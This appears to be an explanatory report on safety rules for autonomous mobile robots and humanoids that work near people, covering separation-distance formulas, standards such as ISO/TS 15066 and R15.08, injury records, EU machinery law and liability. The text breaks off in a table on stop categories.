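# Rules of behaviour for self-directing robots that work alongside people

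## Robots that choose their own movements, and the rules set for them

A self-directing robot chooses its own route or movements within a task instead of repeating a fixed path. Warehouses, factories and hospitals use these robots, mostly to fetch and carry, on floors where their staff walk. Because engineers do not plot each movement beforehand, managers cannot tell workers exactly where a robot will be at a given time. But makers and employers can decide in advance how it behaves around people, and they write rules for this, such as keeping a certain distance, slowing down, stopping, passing on the side that people expect, and obeying some orders but refusing others. A behavioural protocol is a set of rules for what a robot does when people are near it or give it orders.

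Each rule pairs a condition with a response, such as "if anything comes within a metre of the front bumper, brake" or "give way to anyone pushing a bed". A robot needs only a distance sensor and a brake to follow the first rule. To follow the second, it must recognise a bed and a person pushing it, using a moving camera in a crowded corridor, and no maker can promise that its robot will do so every time.

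### The machines

The familiar industrial robot is an arm bolted to the floor inside a cage. An engineer programs a path, and the arm repeats it. At most, the arm uses a camera to choose where to grip a part. Its protocol for people is to keep them out with a fence and to stop if someone opens the gate. Such arms belong to the largest class of robots at work. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, counted about 542,000 regular industrial robots installed in 2024, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*.

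An automated guided vehicle (AGV) is a driverless cart or truck. The traditional kind follows a set line, such as magnetic tape on the floor or a buried wire, and can do little more than stop for an obstacle and start again. If somebody leaves a pallet on the line, the vehicle waits until somebody moves it. Newer AGVs also plan detours, which makes them harder to distinguish from the next type.

An autonomous mobile robot (AMR) is a wheeled robot that uses a stored map of the building to plan its own route and steers around obstacles. It also chooses its speed, up to a limit, and the side on which it passes a person. Its tasks usually come from the software that manages the fleet. Making AMRs is now an established industry, with more than 300 manufacturers according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Foreword WR 2025 Service Robots* (2025).

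Researchers and industry bodies disagree about what counts as a humanoid. The IFR's definition requires a human-like appearance and the ability to operate autonomously in places designed for people, but not legs. Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Factors*, a proposed framework for designing humanoids, reserve "full humanoid" for a robot with two legs and dexterous hands, and want researchers to label wheeled versions as a separate class. The broad sense is more useful here, covering robots with arms and a roughly human build, whether on legs or a wheeled base, but legs matter a good deal for safety. A wheeled base stays put when its motors stop, whereas a legged robot is usually dynamically stable, staying upright only while its motors actively balance it. Cutting the power, the oldest safe response in robotics, may therefore make a legged robot fall on someone next to it.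 Digit 5, a legged warehouse humanoid announced in September 2026, weighs 129 kg, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*.

A humanoid can in principle choose more than any of the other robots: its path, its footing, its arm movements and, where an AI model drives it, how to break an instruction into steps. But most current uses of humanoids are specialised and many still need teleoperation, as the IFR acknowledged in *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), a release carried by LiveNews.co.nz. During teleoperation a person steers the robot from a distance, so the robot is only partly self-directing.

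### The people involved

The maker designs and builds the robot. The installer, known in the trade as an integrator, fits it to a particular building and job. The operator is the employer or site manager who runs it. Staff work beside it, and visitors (a delivery driver, an auditor, a patient's family) walk past it without having agreed to anything.

The main American safety standard for mobile robots in industry, R15.08, follows the same chain from maker to operator. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, it has three parts. Part 1 covers the maker, who has to document the environment in which the robot's risks are acceptable. Part 2, from 2023, covers adapting robots, including whole fleets, to a given application and site. Part 3, from 2026, covers the duties of the user, whom this report calls the operator. The trade association behind the standard reaffirmed Part 1 in 2026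 without technical changes, so its text still dates from 2020, before humanoids were in commercial use.

Part 1 is meant primarily for structured or semi-structured workplaces where the people around the robot have been trained to deal with it. Permanent staff generally have this training, but visitors and agency workers just starting their first shift do not. In a hospital corridor, untrained people may well outnumber trained ones. The operator cannot assume that untrained people know anything about the robot, so the robot's own behaviour has to be enough.

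AI models complicate the handover from maker to operator. The maker of a caged arm can test the arm's one path before delivering it. In *Built for the Real World*, Agility Robotics, which makes Digit, commits to keep monitoring its robots after delivery, because a model may meet conditions that nobody anticipated during development, or its performance may drift. The maker therefore remains involved in how the robot behaves in the operator's workplace. Liu and colleagues argue that the main question for older automation was whether the machine could act safely, whereas a humanoid also raises the questions of whether it should act, on whose authority, and who answers for a failure.

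### Four places where a rule can sit

Suppose an autonomous mobile robot (AMR) is carrying a stack of plastic totes along an aisle towards a blind corner, and a picker (a worker who collects goods for orders) is walking towards the same corner from the other side. The obvious rule is that the robot must not hit her. The people responsible for the robot can put that rule, and gentler ones, in four places, and their choice affects what happens when the robot and the picker meet.

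The **safety controller** is a separate computer, built to a proven reliability, that can override the robot's main software to slow or stop it. On a typical autonomous mobile robot (AMR), it uses a laser scanner that sweeps a zone ahead of the wheels. The controller brakes for any object in that zone, whether it is a picker's shin or a broom handle. Because it doesn't have to tell them apart, engineers can prove that it works. But it acts very late, so the picker is unhurt but has a loaded robot jerk to a halt in front of her knees.

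Makers of humanoids want this layer to tell people from objects. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, an interview with a humanoid maker, the interviewee describes a robot coming down an aisle towards a person. The robot must first recognise a human, "not a stone pillar", and then power off parts of itself. The industry calls this ability to work near people without barriers "cooperative safety". It is difficult to achieve because the robot's response depends on recognising a person, so the recognition has to be as dependable as the brake.

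**The route planner** is the software that computes the robot's path, and its rules are written as penalties or limits. The installer marks the corner on the map as a slow zone and adds a penalty for hugging the inside wall, so that the robot swings wide and its scanner sees round the bend sooner. In half a second, a robot covers 75 centimetres at 1.5 metres a second, but only 25 at half a metre a second. These rules take effect before anyone is in view, so when the picker appears, the robot has room to wait for her or pass at a decent distance. But the planner usually runs among the robot's ordinary software, which nobody has tested to the safety controller's standard, and it can follow only rules that somebody has expressed as geometry.

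Some newer robots are partly directed by an AI model that works with text and images. The maker or operator can write rules for the model in ordinary language, such as "let people go first at corners" or "if someone is carrying a heavy load, back up to make room". A programmer would struggle to express a heavy load as a distance or a numerical penalty, but the model may recognise one from a camera image. It may also understand when a worker waves the robot on. Written rules make good behaviour more likely but do not guarantee it, because the model may misread the wave or respond too late.

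**Site rules** apply to the people. The operator hangs a mirror at the corner, paints a walkway and tells staff to keep to the outside of the bend. McKinsey's interviewee points out that any factory already has a line staff should not cross, because a machine may swing round unexpectedly. Such rules are cheap, and a manager can change them quickly. But they shift part of the effort onto the picker, and they don't protect a visitor who missed the briefing.

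Most sites set rules in several of these places at once, and the rules can conflict. For example, the installer may have tuned the planner to pass people at 40 centimetres, while the safety controller brakes for anything within 60. Every time the robot tries to go round the picker, it stops beside her, and she concludes that it is broken. Each rule is sensible on its own, but the controller's purpose is to override the planner, so the remedy is to retune the planner.

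The safety controller offers the firmest guarantee of the four but has the poorest information about the situation. An AI model can recognise that someone is carrying a tray, waving or in a hurry, but it offers the weakest guarantee. It therefore makes sense to give the controller the rules that prevent injury and leave courtesy to the planner and the model. Some rules are harder to place because they need both a firm guarantee and good information, such as stopping for a person but not for a swinging door.

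### How far deployment has gone by late 2026

Most of the robots these rules govern today move on wheels. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counted almost 250,000 professional service robots shipped in 2025, 24% more than in 2024. Of these, 117,500 were for transport and logistics, according to the breakdown on LiveNews.co.nz.

Humanoids are a small addition to that. In its first count of them, the IFR found that about 7,000 full-size machines, taller than 140 centimetres and meant for commercial or professional use, were sold in 2025. Fewer than that are at work. According to The Straits Times, IFR secretary general Susanne Bieller said that research institutions and companies gathering data to train AI models had bought many of them, and that carmakers were running pilots with single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers per plant.

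Market research firms count more loosely and arrive at higher totals. Three of them published estimates for the first half of 2026. IDC's figures appear in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026), Counterpoint's in *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (Counterpoint Research, 2026), and Smart Analytics Global's in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (TechRepublic, 2026).

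| Firm | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 | Share in working roles, by the firm's own categories |
|---|---|---|
| IDC (from Sellers) | close to 25,000 | about 30% in "real-world work", against about 16% in 2025 |
| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 | manufacturing 13%, warehousing and logistics 5%, service and guidance 19% |
| Smart Analytics Global (from TechRepublic) | about 19,100 | over 70% "industrial and commercial" |

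IDC and Counterpoint broadly agree that 60 to 70% of the machines went to laboratories, schools, shows and data collection. Smart Analytics Global reports nearly the reverse. The firms may be using different categories. A humanoid rented out to dance at a shop opening could count as commercial, and Counterpoint describes a busy market for such rentals in China. That explanation is a guess, but the IDC and Counterpoint estimate looks safer because two of the three counts support it. Counterpoint's percentages imply that about 1,100 humanoids went to warehousing and logistics worldwide in six months. All these figures count shipments, so they don't show how many robots are running on a given day or how many of those share a floor with people.

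Agility, the Oregon company that makes Digit, has one of the longer commercial records. The company says it operates at nine customer sites, including plants or warehouses of the parts maker Schaeffler, the logistics company GXO and Toyota's Canadian manufacturing arm. It also says it has logged more than 65,000 hours, or about seven and a half years of one robot running nonstop, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). At GXO's site in Flowery Branch, Georgia, Digit lifts totes off mobile robots and sets them on conveyors. It has moved more than 100,000 by GXO's count, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). Sellers says this is a small volume for a large distribution centre, and that each humanoid deployment he describes, including BMW's 11-month trial of another maker's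 robots in South Carolina, covers one task in one controlled area.

Agility's operating hours are weaker evidence about rules for robots near people than they seem, because they come almost entirely from robots kept apart from staff. Claims Journal reports that every Digit model before Digit 5 had to work behind physical barriers. Agility designed Digit 5 to work without them, though legged humanoids remain less predictable near people than comparable machines on wheels, according to Claims Journal. Customers do not have Digit 5 yet. Agility expects early access in the first half of 2027 and general availability by the end of that year, techAU reports. *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging*, an earlier eWeek article, gave December 2026 as the arrival date for the first units.

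Gartner, whose prediction Sellers cites, expects fewer than 20 companies to have humanoid robots in production use in manufacturing or supply chains through 2028. Supply is a further constraint in the United States, where the Federal Communications Commission stopped authorising new models of foreign-made mobile robots on 28 July 2026, though models it had already certified may still be sold. IDC does not expect American humanoid makers to reach mass production until the end of 2028 (*What Does the US Robotics Ban on Foreign Imports Really Mean?*, 2026).

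In November 2026, GXO and the robot maker Apptronik announced that they intend to put up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo humanoids into GXO warehouses over four years (*GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, Robotics & Automation News, 2026). They plan to begin an expanded round of trials in working warehouses in 2027 and to start deployment in North America late that year. The two companies have made the rollout conditional on agreed targets for performance and safety.

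## Why developers and employers set these rules

Developers and employers give five reasons for setting rules on how robots behave near people. The robots carry enough energy to hurt someone. Nobody can predict exactly where they will go. The people around them are busy, and some have had no training. Fencing off every robot would defeat the purpose of buying ones that move around. And if someone gets hurt, the employer is held responsible. The evidence is much stronger for some of these reasons than for others.

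### Enough energy to injure

The energy of a moving body is half its mass times the square of its speed, so Digit 5, the 129 kg warehouse humanoid, would carry about 145 joules at a brisk walk of 1.5 metres a second and four times that at double the speed. Toppling over would release up to 1,100 joules, nearly eight times the energy of its walk, assuming its centre of mass is about 90 centimetres above the floor. Michele Silva of Reynolds & Moore, a safety engineering firm, warned in a Wall Street Journal report on Mint that a humanoid that loses power "can fall over and crush you".

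Paez Granados and Billard (2022), in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, crashed a service robot into an adult dummy and a child dummy at 3.1 metres a second, about jogging pace. They put the risk of a serious chest injury to a child at 50%, and the risk of a broken shin to an adult at 33%. Both the adult and the child also risked severe head injuries from hitting the ground. The same robot at 1.5 metres a second would have less than a quarter of the energy, so these results overstate the danger from most indoor robots. But indoor robots are slow partly because of speed limits, which are among the rules this report covers.

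### What the accident records show

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths in 26 years. Layne searched the federal census of deaths at work for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "AGV", then read each description to confirm that a robot was involved. The definition is broad and would include a worker who fell from a height while repairing a robot.

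The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal research agency for workplace safety, has also given a higher figure of at least 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, which EHS Today and Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways* repeated. Layne, who works at the same agency, found fewer deaths over a longer period, so the two counts must have used different criteria. The earlier count may include deaths where the description mentions a robot that played no part, but this is a guess. Layne's figure is better to use because the paper sets out its keywords and checks. Layne still believes it is too low, since some descriptions lacked detail and the search left out terms such as "AMR".

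Of the 41 deaths, 34 involved fixed robots and seven involved mobile ones. In 25 cases, running equipment caught or compressed the worker. Even a slow machine can do this, because its motor may keep pushing after contact. At least 24 people died during maintenance, often while clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Layne also describes a worker who was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it restarted and crushed them.

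In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders and colleagues (2024) studied injuries that people mostly survived, using the reports that employers must send to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator, after severe injuries. They found 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022. Fixed robots were involved in 54 of these, which led to 66 injuries, mostly amputated fingers and broken bones in the head and torso. The other 23 accidents involved mobile robots and led to 27 injuries, mostly broken legs and feet, as one would expect from low, heavy machines that run into people or over their feet. They conclude that collision-avoidance systems need to detect individual limbs, not just whole people.

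Minor injuries appear in a third record. For *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) searched the claims that injured employees made on the state's insurance scheme. Three reviewers read each possible match and kept 1,076. About 85% of these were for medical care only, with at most a week off work. Around a fifth were for overexertion, such as straining a back while loading parts for a robot, so "robot-related" here often does not mean that a robot hit anyone.

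| Record | Years | What it counts | Fixed robots | Mobile robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | 1992–2017 | 41 deaths | 34 | 7 (17%) |
| Sanders and colleagues | 2015–2022 | 77 accidents with severe injuries | 54 | 23 (30%) |
| Suresh and colleagues | 2001–2020 | 1,076 compensation claims | 937 | 64 (6%) |

In the Ohio data, the reviewers could not tell which kind of robot was involved in the remaining 75 claims. Mobile robots have their largest share in the most recent record, perhaps because there were more of them by then. But none of the three records includes the number of robots in use or the hours people spent near them, so they can't be used to determine whether a mobile robot is more dangerous than a fixed arm. "Mobile" also includes both carts that follow a line and robots that plan their own routes. Most of the deaths appeared to involve traditional industrial robots, according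 to Layne. The records show that robots, including mobile ones, can injure and kill, but they contain little about self-directing robots.

There is also evidence that robots make work safer overall. EHS Today's *Industrial Robots Can Reduce Injuries* describes a study of American workplaces from 2005 to 2011, in which an extra 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers was associated with about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 full-time workers. This supports using robots, but it is a poor reason to run them without rules, because the workers whom a robot spares from a dangerous job may not be the ones who have to walk past it.

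### Unpredictable paths and busy people

*Identifying human robot interaction (HRI) incident archetypes*, an analysis of 303 accident reports, puts more than 60% of the accidents under "unexpected activation", where the surprise was that the machine moved at all. This can happen just as easily with a bolted-down arm on a programmed path as with a robot that picks its own route. The reports are therefore strong evidence for rules about starting and restarting near people. They are much weaker evidence that a self-directing robot's choice of route itself hurts people, even though nobody can know its exact path beforehand.

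Letting robots choose their own routes may still add a risk that is too new to have shown up yet. When an AI model runs a humanoid, the robot's behaviour is probabilistic, according to the Wall Street Journal report published on Mint. A worker who has watched a robot go left round a pillar a hundred times may still be wrong about which way it will go next.

The Ohio claims include 114 from employees of temporary staffing agencies, more than a tenth of the total, and 98 of those people were working in factories. Suresh and colleagues point out that temporary workers often don't know the workplace and have had too little safety training. They did not compare the 114 claims with the number of agency workers on those sites, so we can't tell from the figure whether agency workers get hurt more often. But the claims do show that the people working near robots include many who are new to the employer.

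Training is not a complete answer either. Many of those killed are maintenance workers, who presumably know the machines better than most of their colleagues. In the investigated deaths that Layne describes, the worker came into contact with a robot that nobody had properly powered down or locked out (fixed in the off position so that no one can switch it back on). Someone who has to get a stopped line moving will be tempted to skip that step. This is a reason to build the safe response into the machine instead of relying on people to remember a procedure. Gentler rules, such as keeping a polite distance when passing people, also can't protect someone who has an arm inside the robot.

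### What a fence costs

Fences protect people well as long as people and robots stay on opposite sides, so the case for behavioural rules depends on why a company would want to remove the fences. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, gave the commercial reason when the company launched Digit 5, saying in a Claims Journal article that a customer cannot put 150 robots into a warehouse if every one has to be "surrounded by a 10-by-20 plexiglass set of walls". Assuming he meant feet, each enclosure would take up 200 square feet, and 150 of them would take up 30,000 square feet (about 2,800 square metres), not counting space to walk between them.

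The walls also restrict what work a robot can do. A robot inside an enclosure can move totes between two fixed points, but it cannot cross an aisle to help at another station. According to the same article, the barriers limited which human tasks the earlier Digits could take on.

Diez was selling a robot whose main attraction is that it needs no walls. His company, Agility, has a strong interest in larger orders, having made an operating loss of $140 million in 2025 on revenue of about $1.8 million. His argument is sound for a fleet of 150 robots spread among staff, but weaker for three robots at the end of a conveyor, where a few panels cost little and the robots don't need to leave. A warehouse can also put one fence round a whole robot zone and keep people out. Neither kind of fencing is possible in a hospital corridor, where patients and beds share the floor with the delivery robot.

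An employer that removes the fence faces a different problem, because a robot that halts for every passer-by gets little done. A law-firm article on Mondaq, first published in April 2026, describes how unfinished work piles up and supervisors scramble to reassign people when a humanoid robot that a production line depends on stops. The employer therefore wants rules strict enough to prevent injuries and precise enough to avoid needless stops.

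### What the law requires

In the United States, employers have a general duty to provide a workplace free from serious, recognised hazards, according to the Mondaq article. This duty covers robots but sets no speed or distance limits for them. When NIOSH set up its robotics research centre in 2017, its director at the time, John Howard, said that "little government guidance or policy exists" on bringing robots safely into workplaces, according to EHS Today. Employers have to work out what is adequate, usually with the help of industry standards. After an accident, a written protocol is evidence that the employer tried to do so. An employer would also struggle to call a hazard unrecognised if the robot's manual warned of it.

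European law is more specific and places many of its duties on makers. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a notice from a French organisation that follows workplace risks, still gave that date in August 2026, after the EU had amended the Regulation. There is no transition period in which makers can choose between the old and new rules, but dealers may keep selling machines that were already lawfully on the market.

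One aim of the new Machinery Regulation was to cover autonomous mobile machinery better, according to *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, a notice from CEMA, the trade body for farm machinery. The regulation's requirements for control systems include rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with varying levels of autonomy. The control system must not let such a machine act outside its defined task and movement space, so a maker that cannot state the robot's path must still set limits on it. It must be possible to correct the machine at any time. If software performs a safety function, the system must be able to record data on its safety decisions, and the data must stay available for a year.

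This passage may not cover every self-directing robot. It clearly seems to cover a robot that keeps learning after delivery. An ordinary AMR computes new routes all day, but its code stays the same, so a lawyer could argue that nothing about it evolves. The Regulation's general requirements, including the ban on unexpected starts, apply to the AMR either way.

The Machinery Regulation separately requires a special conformity assessment for self-evolving systems that use machine learning to perform a safety function. A camera system that recognises a person and makes the robot stop could be one. The amendment of July 2026 will also bring the EU's requirements for high-risk AI into the Regulation by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP explains that this is meant to spare makers a separate assessment under the AI Act.

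The European Union text also deals with stress. Its ergonomics section requires makers to reduce the operator's discomfort, fatigue and psychological stress to the minimum possible. Here, unlike in the rest of this report, "operator" means the person who installs, runs, cleans, repairs or moves the machine. The section on moving parts covers people who share a space with the machine without working with it, such as a picker who walks past and is not an operator in this sense. Makers must adapt their protection against dangerous contact, and against the psychological stress of interacting with the machine, to suit these people.

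The ergonomics section also sets legal requirements in Europe for how self-evolving machines interact with people. Where relevant, makers must adapt these machines to respond to people appropriately, for example through words, gestures or body movement, and to communicate their planned actions to operators clearly. The text sets no threshold for stress, so makers will have to turn to studies of how safe people feel near robots.

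### Who answers for an injury

If a humanoid robot bumps into a worker and injures them, the company that runs the site, the robot's maker, the installer who tuned its routes, or all of them could be responsible. The Mondaq article lists these possibilities without choosing between them, and advises companies to settle who is responsible in their contracts before an accident.

Who is liable will usually depend on what went wrong. When an AMR meets a picker at a blind corner, the claim would probably be against the maker if the scanner failed because of a design fault, the installer if it drew the slow zone two metres too short, or the employer if a site manager deleted the slow zone to save time. Real accidents often involve more than one of these faults. A contract can only determine which company pays, and it doesn't release the employer from its duty to keep the workplace safe.

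Injured American employees normally claim on their employer's workers' compensation insurance, which pays for medical care and part of their lost wages. In return they generally cannot sue the employer, so any lawsuit is more likely to target the robot's maker or installer. Most claims are small. The median in Ohio was $532, according to Suresh and colleagues, but six people left permanently unable to work accounted for about half of the $8.3 million total, averaging about $678,000 each. An employer's main reason to spend money on careful rules is therefore the rare disabling injury, along with the stoppage and inspection that follow it.

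In Europe, a company that builds machinery for its own use counts as a manufacturer and has a manufacturer's duties. The Regulation also defines a "substantial modification" as a physical or digital change that the maker did not plan, that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and that calls for new protective measures. An employer that reprograms its robots in this way would find it hard to blame the maker for the result. Until official standards on AI in machinery exist, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers that want to avoid liability to assess risks against current technical standards and take account of the state of science and technology.

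### The clean record of humanoids

A sceptic can object that these are a lot of rules for a problem that has hardly occurred. In mid-2026, makers of humanoid robots said they knew of nobody their robots had seriously hurt or killed, Mint reported. Some companies also build robots that are unlikely to hurt anyone. Cobot, founded by Brad Porter, makes wheeled robots with arms, which push carts in hospitals. They move at walking speed, have no crushing grip and, in Porter's words, "don't need to impart a lot of energy into this space".

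Porter's approach weakens the argument from energy, and a low, wheeled base largely removes the danger of the robot falling over. But the approach relies on limiting speed and strength, so he accepts the need for limits and builds some into the hardware. A weak robot can still roll over a foot or block a bed being wheeled to surgery. It may also bump into a frail patient, who could be badly hurt by the fall even if the bump was harmless.

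The clean record is weaker evidence than it seems, because humanoids have spent so little time among people without a barrier. Even if nobody was seriously injured in Agility's 65,000 operating hours, the true rate could still be as high as about one serious injury per 21,700 robot-hours. This follows from a standard statistical rule, which sets the upper limit (with 95% confidence) at three divided by the number of hours without an event. At that rate, a site with 20 robots, each running 2,000 hours a year, would average nearly two serious injuries a year. The limit could be higher still for robots working among people without a barrier, since almost all of Agility's hours took place behind barriers.

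Humanoids have already had mishaps outside workplaces, where crowds do get close to them. Mint mentions one humanoid that danced uncontrollably in a restaurant and another that kicked a small child during a performance in China. Wheeled robots and driverless trucks have spent far more time around staff, and they caused most of the broken legs and feet in the OSHA reports. Heavier machines that can also fall over are unlikely to do better without rules.

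Makers may also fail to hear about injuries. When Layne wrote, the coding system for American workplace deaths had no separate category for robots, so the study had to rely on keywords. NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types* reports that investigators in Washington State still find cases by searching injury records for particular words, and suggests that a standard classification would help. Until one exists, an injury that a humanoid causes in a warehouse could be recorded as an accident with unspecified machinery.

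## Keeping distance, slowing and stopping

A robot that shares a floor with people has to detect a person, slow down, stop before touching them and start again only when nobody is in the way. Engineers have well-tested ways to make a wheeled robot do all of this. A legged robot can detect a person and slow down in the same way, but stopping can make it fall, so its makers have to find another safe response for when a person comes too close.

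### From detection to restart

The laser scanner on a typical autonomous mobile robot (AMR) measures the distance to whatever its beam hits, many times a second. The installer sets two zones in front of the robot, which slows down when something enters the outer zone and stops when something enters the inner one. A faster robot needs more room to stop, so the scanner switches to larger zones as the robot speeds up and to smaller ones as it slows.

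When the picker comes round the blind corner into the outer zone, the robot slows down. Its inner zone shrinks as it slows, so it can pass her at low speed if she keeps to her side. If she steps into the inner zone, a sensor detects her and the safety controller triggers an automatic stop, called a protective stop, and holds the robot still while she is there. Once the zone has been clear for a moment, the robot usually flashes a light or beeps and then drives on by itself.

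An emergency stop differs from an automatic stop because a person triggers it, normally with a red button. The robot must then stay still until somebody has checked the area, released the button and given a separate command to start.

A robot that restarts automatically can hit someone its scanner cannot see. If it scans only ahead, it may move off when the zone in front is clear, even if a technician is kneeling behind it to free a wheel. Technicians are supposed to lock the robot out first, but the accident records show that they do not always do so. Many of the recorded accidents began with a machine moving unexpectedly, so the rule for restarting needs as much thought as the rule for stopping.

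### The separation formula

The best-known way to work out the stopping zone comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robot arms that work near people without a fence. One of its methods is speed and separation monitoring. NIST, the American measurement institute, describes this as preventing contact between a moving robot and a person by limiting the robot's speed and keeping enough distance between them. The control system keeps comparing the actual gap with a minimum, S, and stops the robot if the gap is smaller. For steady speeds, the formula is:

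S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + B + C + Z

- v_h is the person's speed towards the robot.
- T_r is the reaction time, from the moment the person comes too close until the brakes begin to act.
- T_s is the stopping time, from the start of braking until the robot is still.
- v_r is the robot's speed towards the person.
- B is the distance the robot covers while braking.
- C is the intrusion distance, which is how far a hand or foot can reach towards the robot before the sensor registers it.
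- Z is an allowance for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

The first term is therefore how far the person walks before the robot stops, and the second is how far the robot travels before it starts to brake.

In this example, the person walks at 1.6 metres a second, the usual assumption when no sensor measures their speed. The robot reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared, and C and Z add up to 0.3 metres. The robot then takes one second to brake from 1.5 metres a second, and 0.2 seconds to brake from 0.3 metres a second.

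| Part of the gap, in metres | Robot at 1.5 m/s | Robot at 0.3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's walk, v_h(T_r + T_s) | 1.92 | 0.64 |
| Robot's travel before braking, v_r·T_r | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Braking distance, B | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Intrusion and measurement error, C + Z | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Minimum gap, S | 3.27 | 1.03 |

At both speeds, more than half of the gap comes from the person's walking. Slowing the robot helps mainly because it gives her less time to walk towards it before it stops. A slow sensor gives her more time. At 1.5 metres a second, every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 31 centimetres to the gap. Brakes twice as strong would cut the gap from 3.27 metres to about 2.1, but they might also make a stack of totes slide off the robot.

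An installer can also use the formula backwards to set the speed limit for the slow zone on the robot's map. If a shelf at the corner hides the picker until she is two metres away, the robot must not go faster than about 0.88 metres a second there.

The formula ensures only that the robot stops before it can touch anyone. If the picker keeps walking, the gap when the robot stops may be as small as the 0.3 metres of C and Z, which is closer than most people like, and she can still walk into the stationary robot. COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Maintaining a Safe Distance to Humans* (2021), a test procedure from a European project on robot safety, has the tester measure this remaining gap once the arm has come to a full stop.

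### What the standards for mobile robots ask instead

The formula in ISO/TS 15066 was written for robot arms, and the specification's content is now part of the main standard for them, as ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* explains. A report on standards for humanoids by a study group at the engineering association IEEE (2025) points out that the specification applies only to arms that stand on the ground, run on fixed tracks or sit on a base that stays upright by itself. These arms stay in place when they stop.

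Driverless trucks, including many AMRs in warehouses, come under a different international standard, ISO 3691-4. In the United States, the R15.08 series covers industrial mobile robots. According to IEEE, none of the existing mobile-robot standards sets a fixed separation distance, so the designer has to calculate how much room the robot needs to stop safely or avoid a dangerous collision. That distance depends on the robot's speed, brakes and load, so a heavily laden truck may need a much longer zone than an empty one.

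The gap needed depends greatly on whether the designer also counts the person's movement. Without it, the gap for the robot at 1.5 metres a second falls from 3.27 metres to 1.35. A 1.35-metre zone protects someone standing in the robot's path, but someone walking briskly towards the robot may reach it before it stops. For the fuller calculation, IEEE refers to ISO 13855, a general machinery standard revised in 2024. Adapted to a mobile robot, it requires designers to consider the relative speed of robot and person and the time the robot needs to reach a safe state.

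ISO 4448-1, a technical report on robots in public areas, comes closest to setting a fixed distance. It introduces a "shy distance", the minimum that a robot should try to keep from bystanders who are inattentive, untrained and not involved in its work. This description fits a patient's family in a hospital corridor but not warehouse staff. An operator whose site has many visitors could reasonably add a similar fixed margin to the calculated gap.

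### Limits on contact force

A collaborative arm that hands a part to a worker cannot stay a metre away. For such jobs, ISO/TS 15066 has a second method, power and force limiting, which allows contact but restricts its force. The specification includes data for setting force thresholds that avoid pain or discomfort, according to Control Design's *ISO/TS 15066:2016 takes a step closer to human-robot interaction*.

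The thresholds depend on whether the person can pull away. The specification, as reproduced by Certifico, calls a contact "transient" if the body part can recoil from the robot, as when a robot arm knocks someone's elbow aside. A contact is "quasi-static" if the robot can clamp the body part against something, such as a hand against a table. The limits for quasi-static contact are lower because the force continues. A mobile robot can also cause this kind of contact by pinning a foot against a rack.

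A maker of mobile robots cannot adopt the contact force limits for robot arms and declare small bumps acceptable. According to IEEE, those limits assume a person who is working with the robot and expects contact, and they generally do not cover accidental contact with a bystander. For humanoids, the study group considers the limits "completely unknown", partly because nobody has established how the force would spread across the robot's many possible contact surfaces. Makers of legged warehouse robots therefore rely on distance. Agility Robotics defines cooperative safety as working in the same space as people "at a safe distance", so even a robot without a fence is not supposed to touch anyone.

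### What caution costs

A corridor 2.4 metres wide is narrower than the gap the example robot needs at 1.5 metres a second. If the robot has to allow for a person turning towards it at any moment, it can never pass anyone there at that speed. At 0.3 metres a second it needs only 1.03 metres, so a narrow robot keeping to one wall can get past a person who keeps to the other. But travelling ten metres then takes 33 seconds instead of seven.

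The problem is worse in crowds. A circle with a radius of 1.03 metres covers about 3.3 square metres, so with one person per 3.3 square metres of floor, the robot will have one person inside its circle on average, even at its slowest speed. At 1.5 metres a second, the same is true with only one person per 34 square metres. These figures treat the robot as a point and ignore the direction in which people are walking. A real robot's width makes matters worse, but if its sensors are good enough, the robot can ignore people who are behind it or moving away.

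In a crowd, a robot's route planner predicts where each person may go and adds a margin for error around each prediction. The further ahead it predicts, the wider the margins become, until they overlap and leave no free path. The robot then stands still or shuffles back and forth, which robotics researchers call the freezing robot problem. People get through the same crowd because they expect others to make a little room, and others usually do.

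A planner can also learn to expect people to make room, which prevents some of the freezing. The safety controller can't rely on this, because it must protect people who don't make room. The robot will therefore still stop whenever someone enters the controller's zone, however good the planner is. A robot stopped in the middle of a hospital corridor may block a bed, so at some sites it may be better to send the robot by another corridor or keep it out of the main one at shift change.

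### Why a legged robot cannot simply switch off

The electrical standard for machinery, IEC 60204-1, divides stops into three categories according to what happens to the power. An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, so it always ends with the power off.

| Category | Power to the motors | A wheeled robot | A legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off at once | Brakes and stays upright | Will probably fall |
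| 1 | On until the robot has stopped, then off | Slows smoothly and stays upright | Falls unless it first reaches a pose that holds without power |
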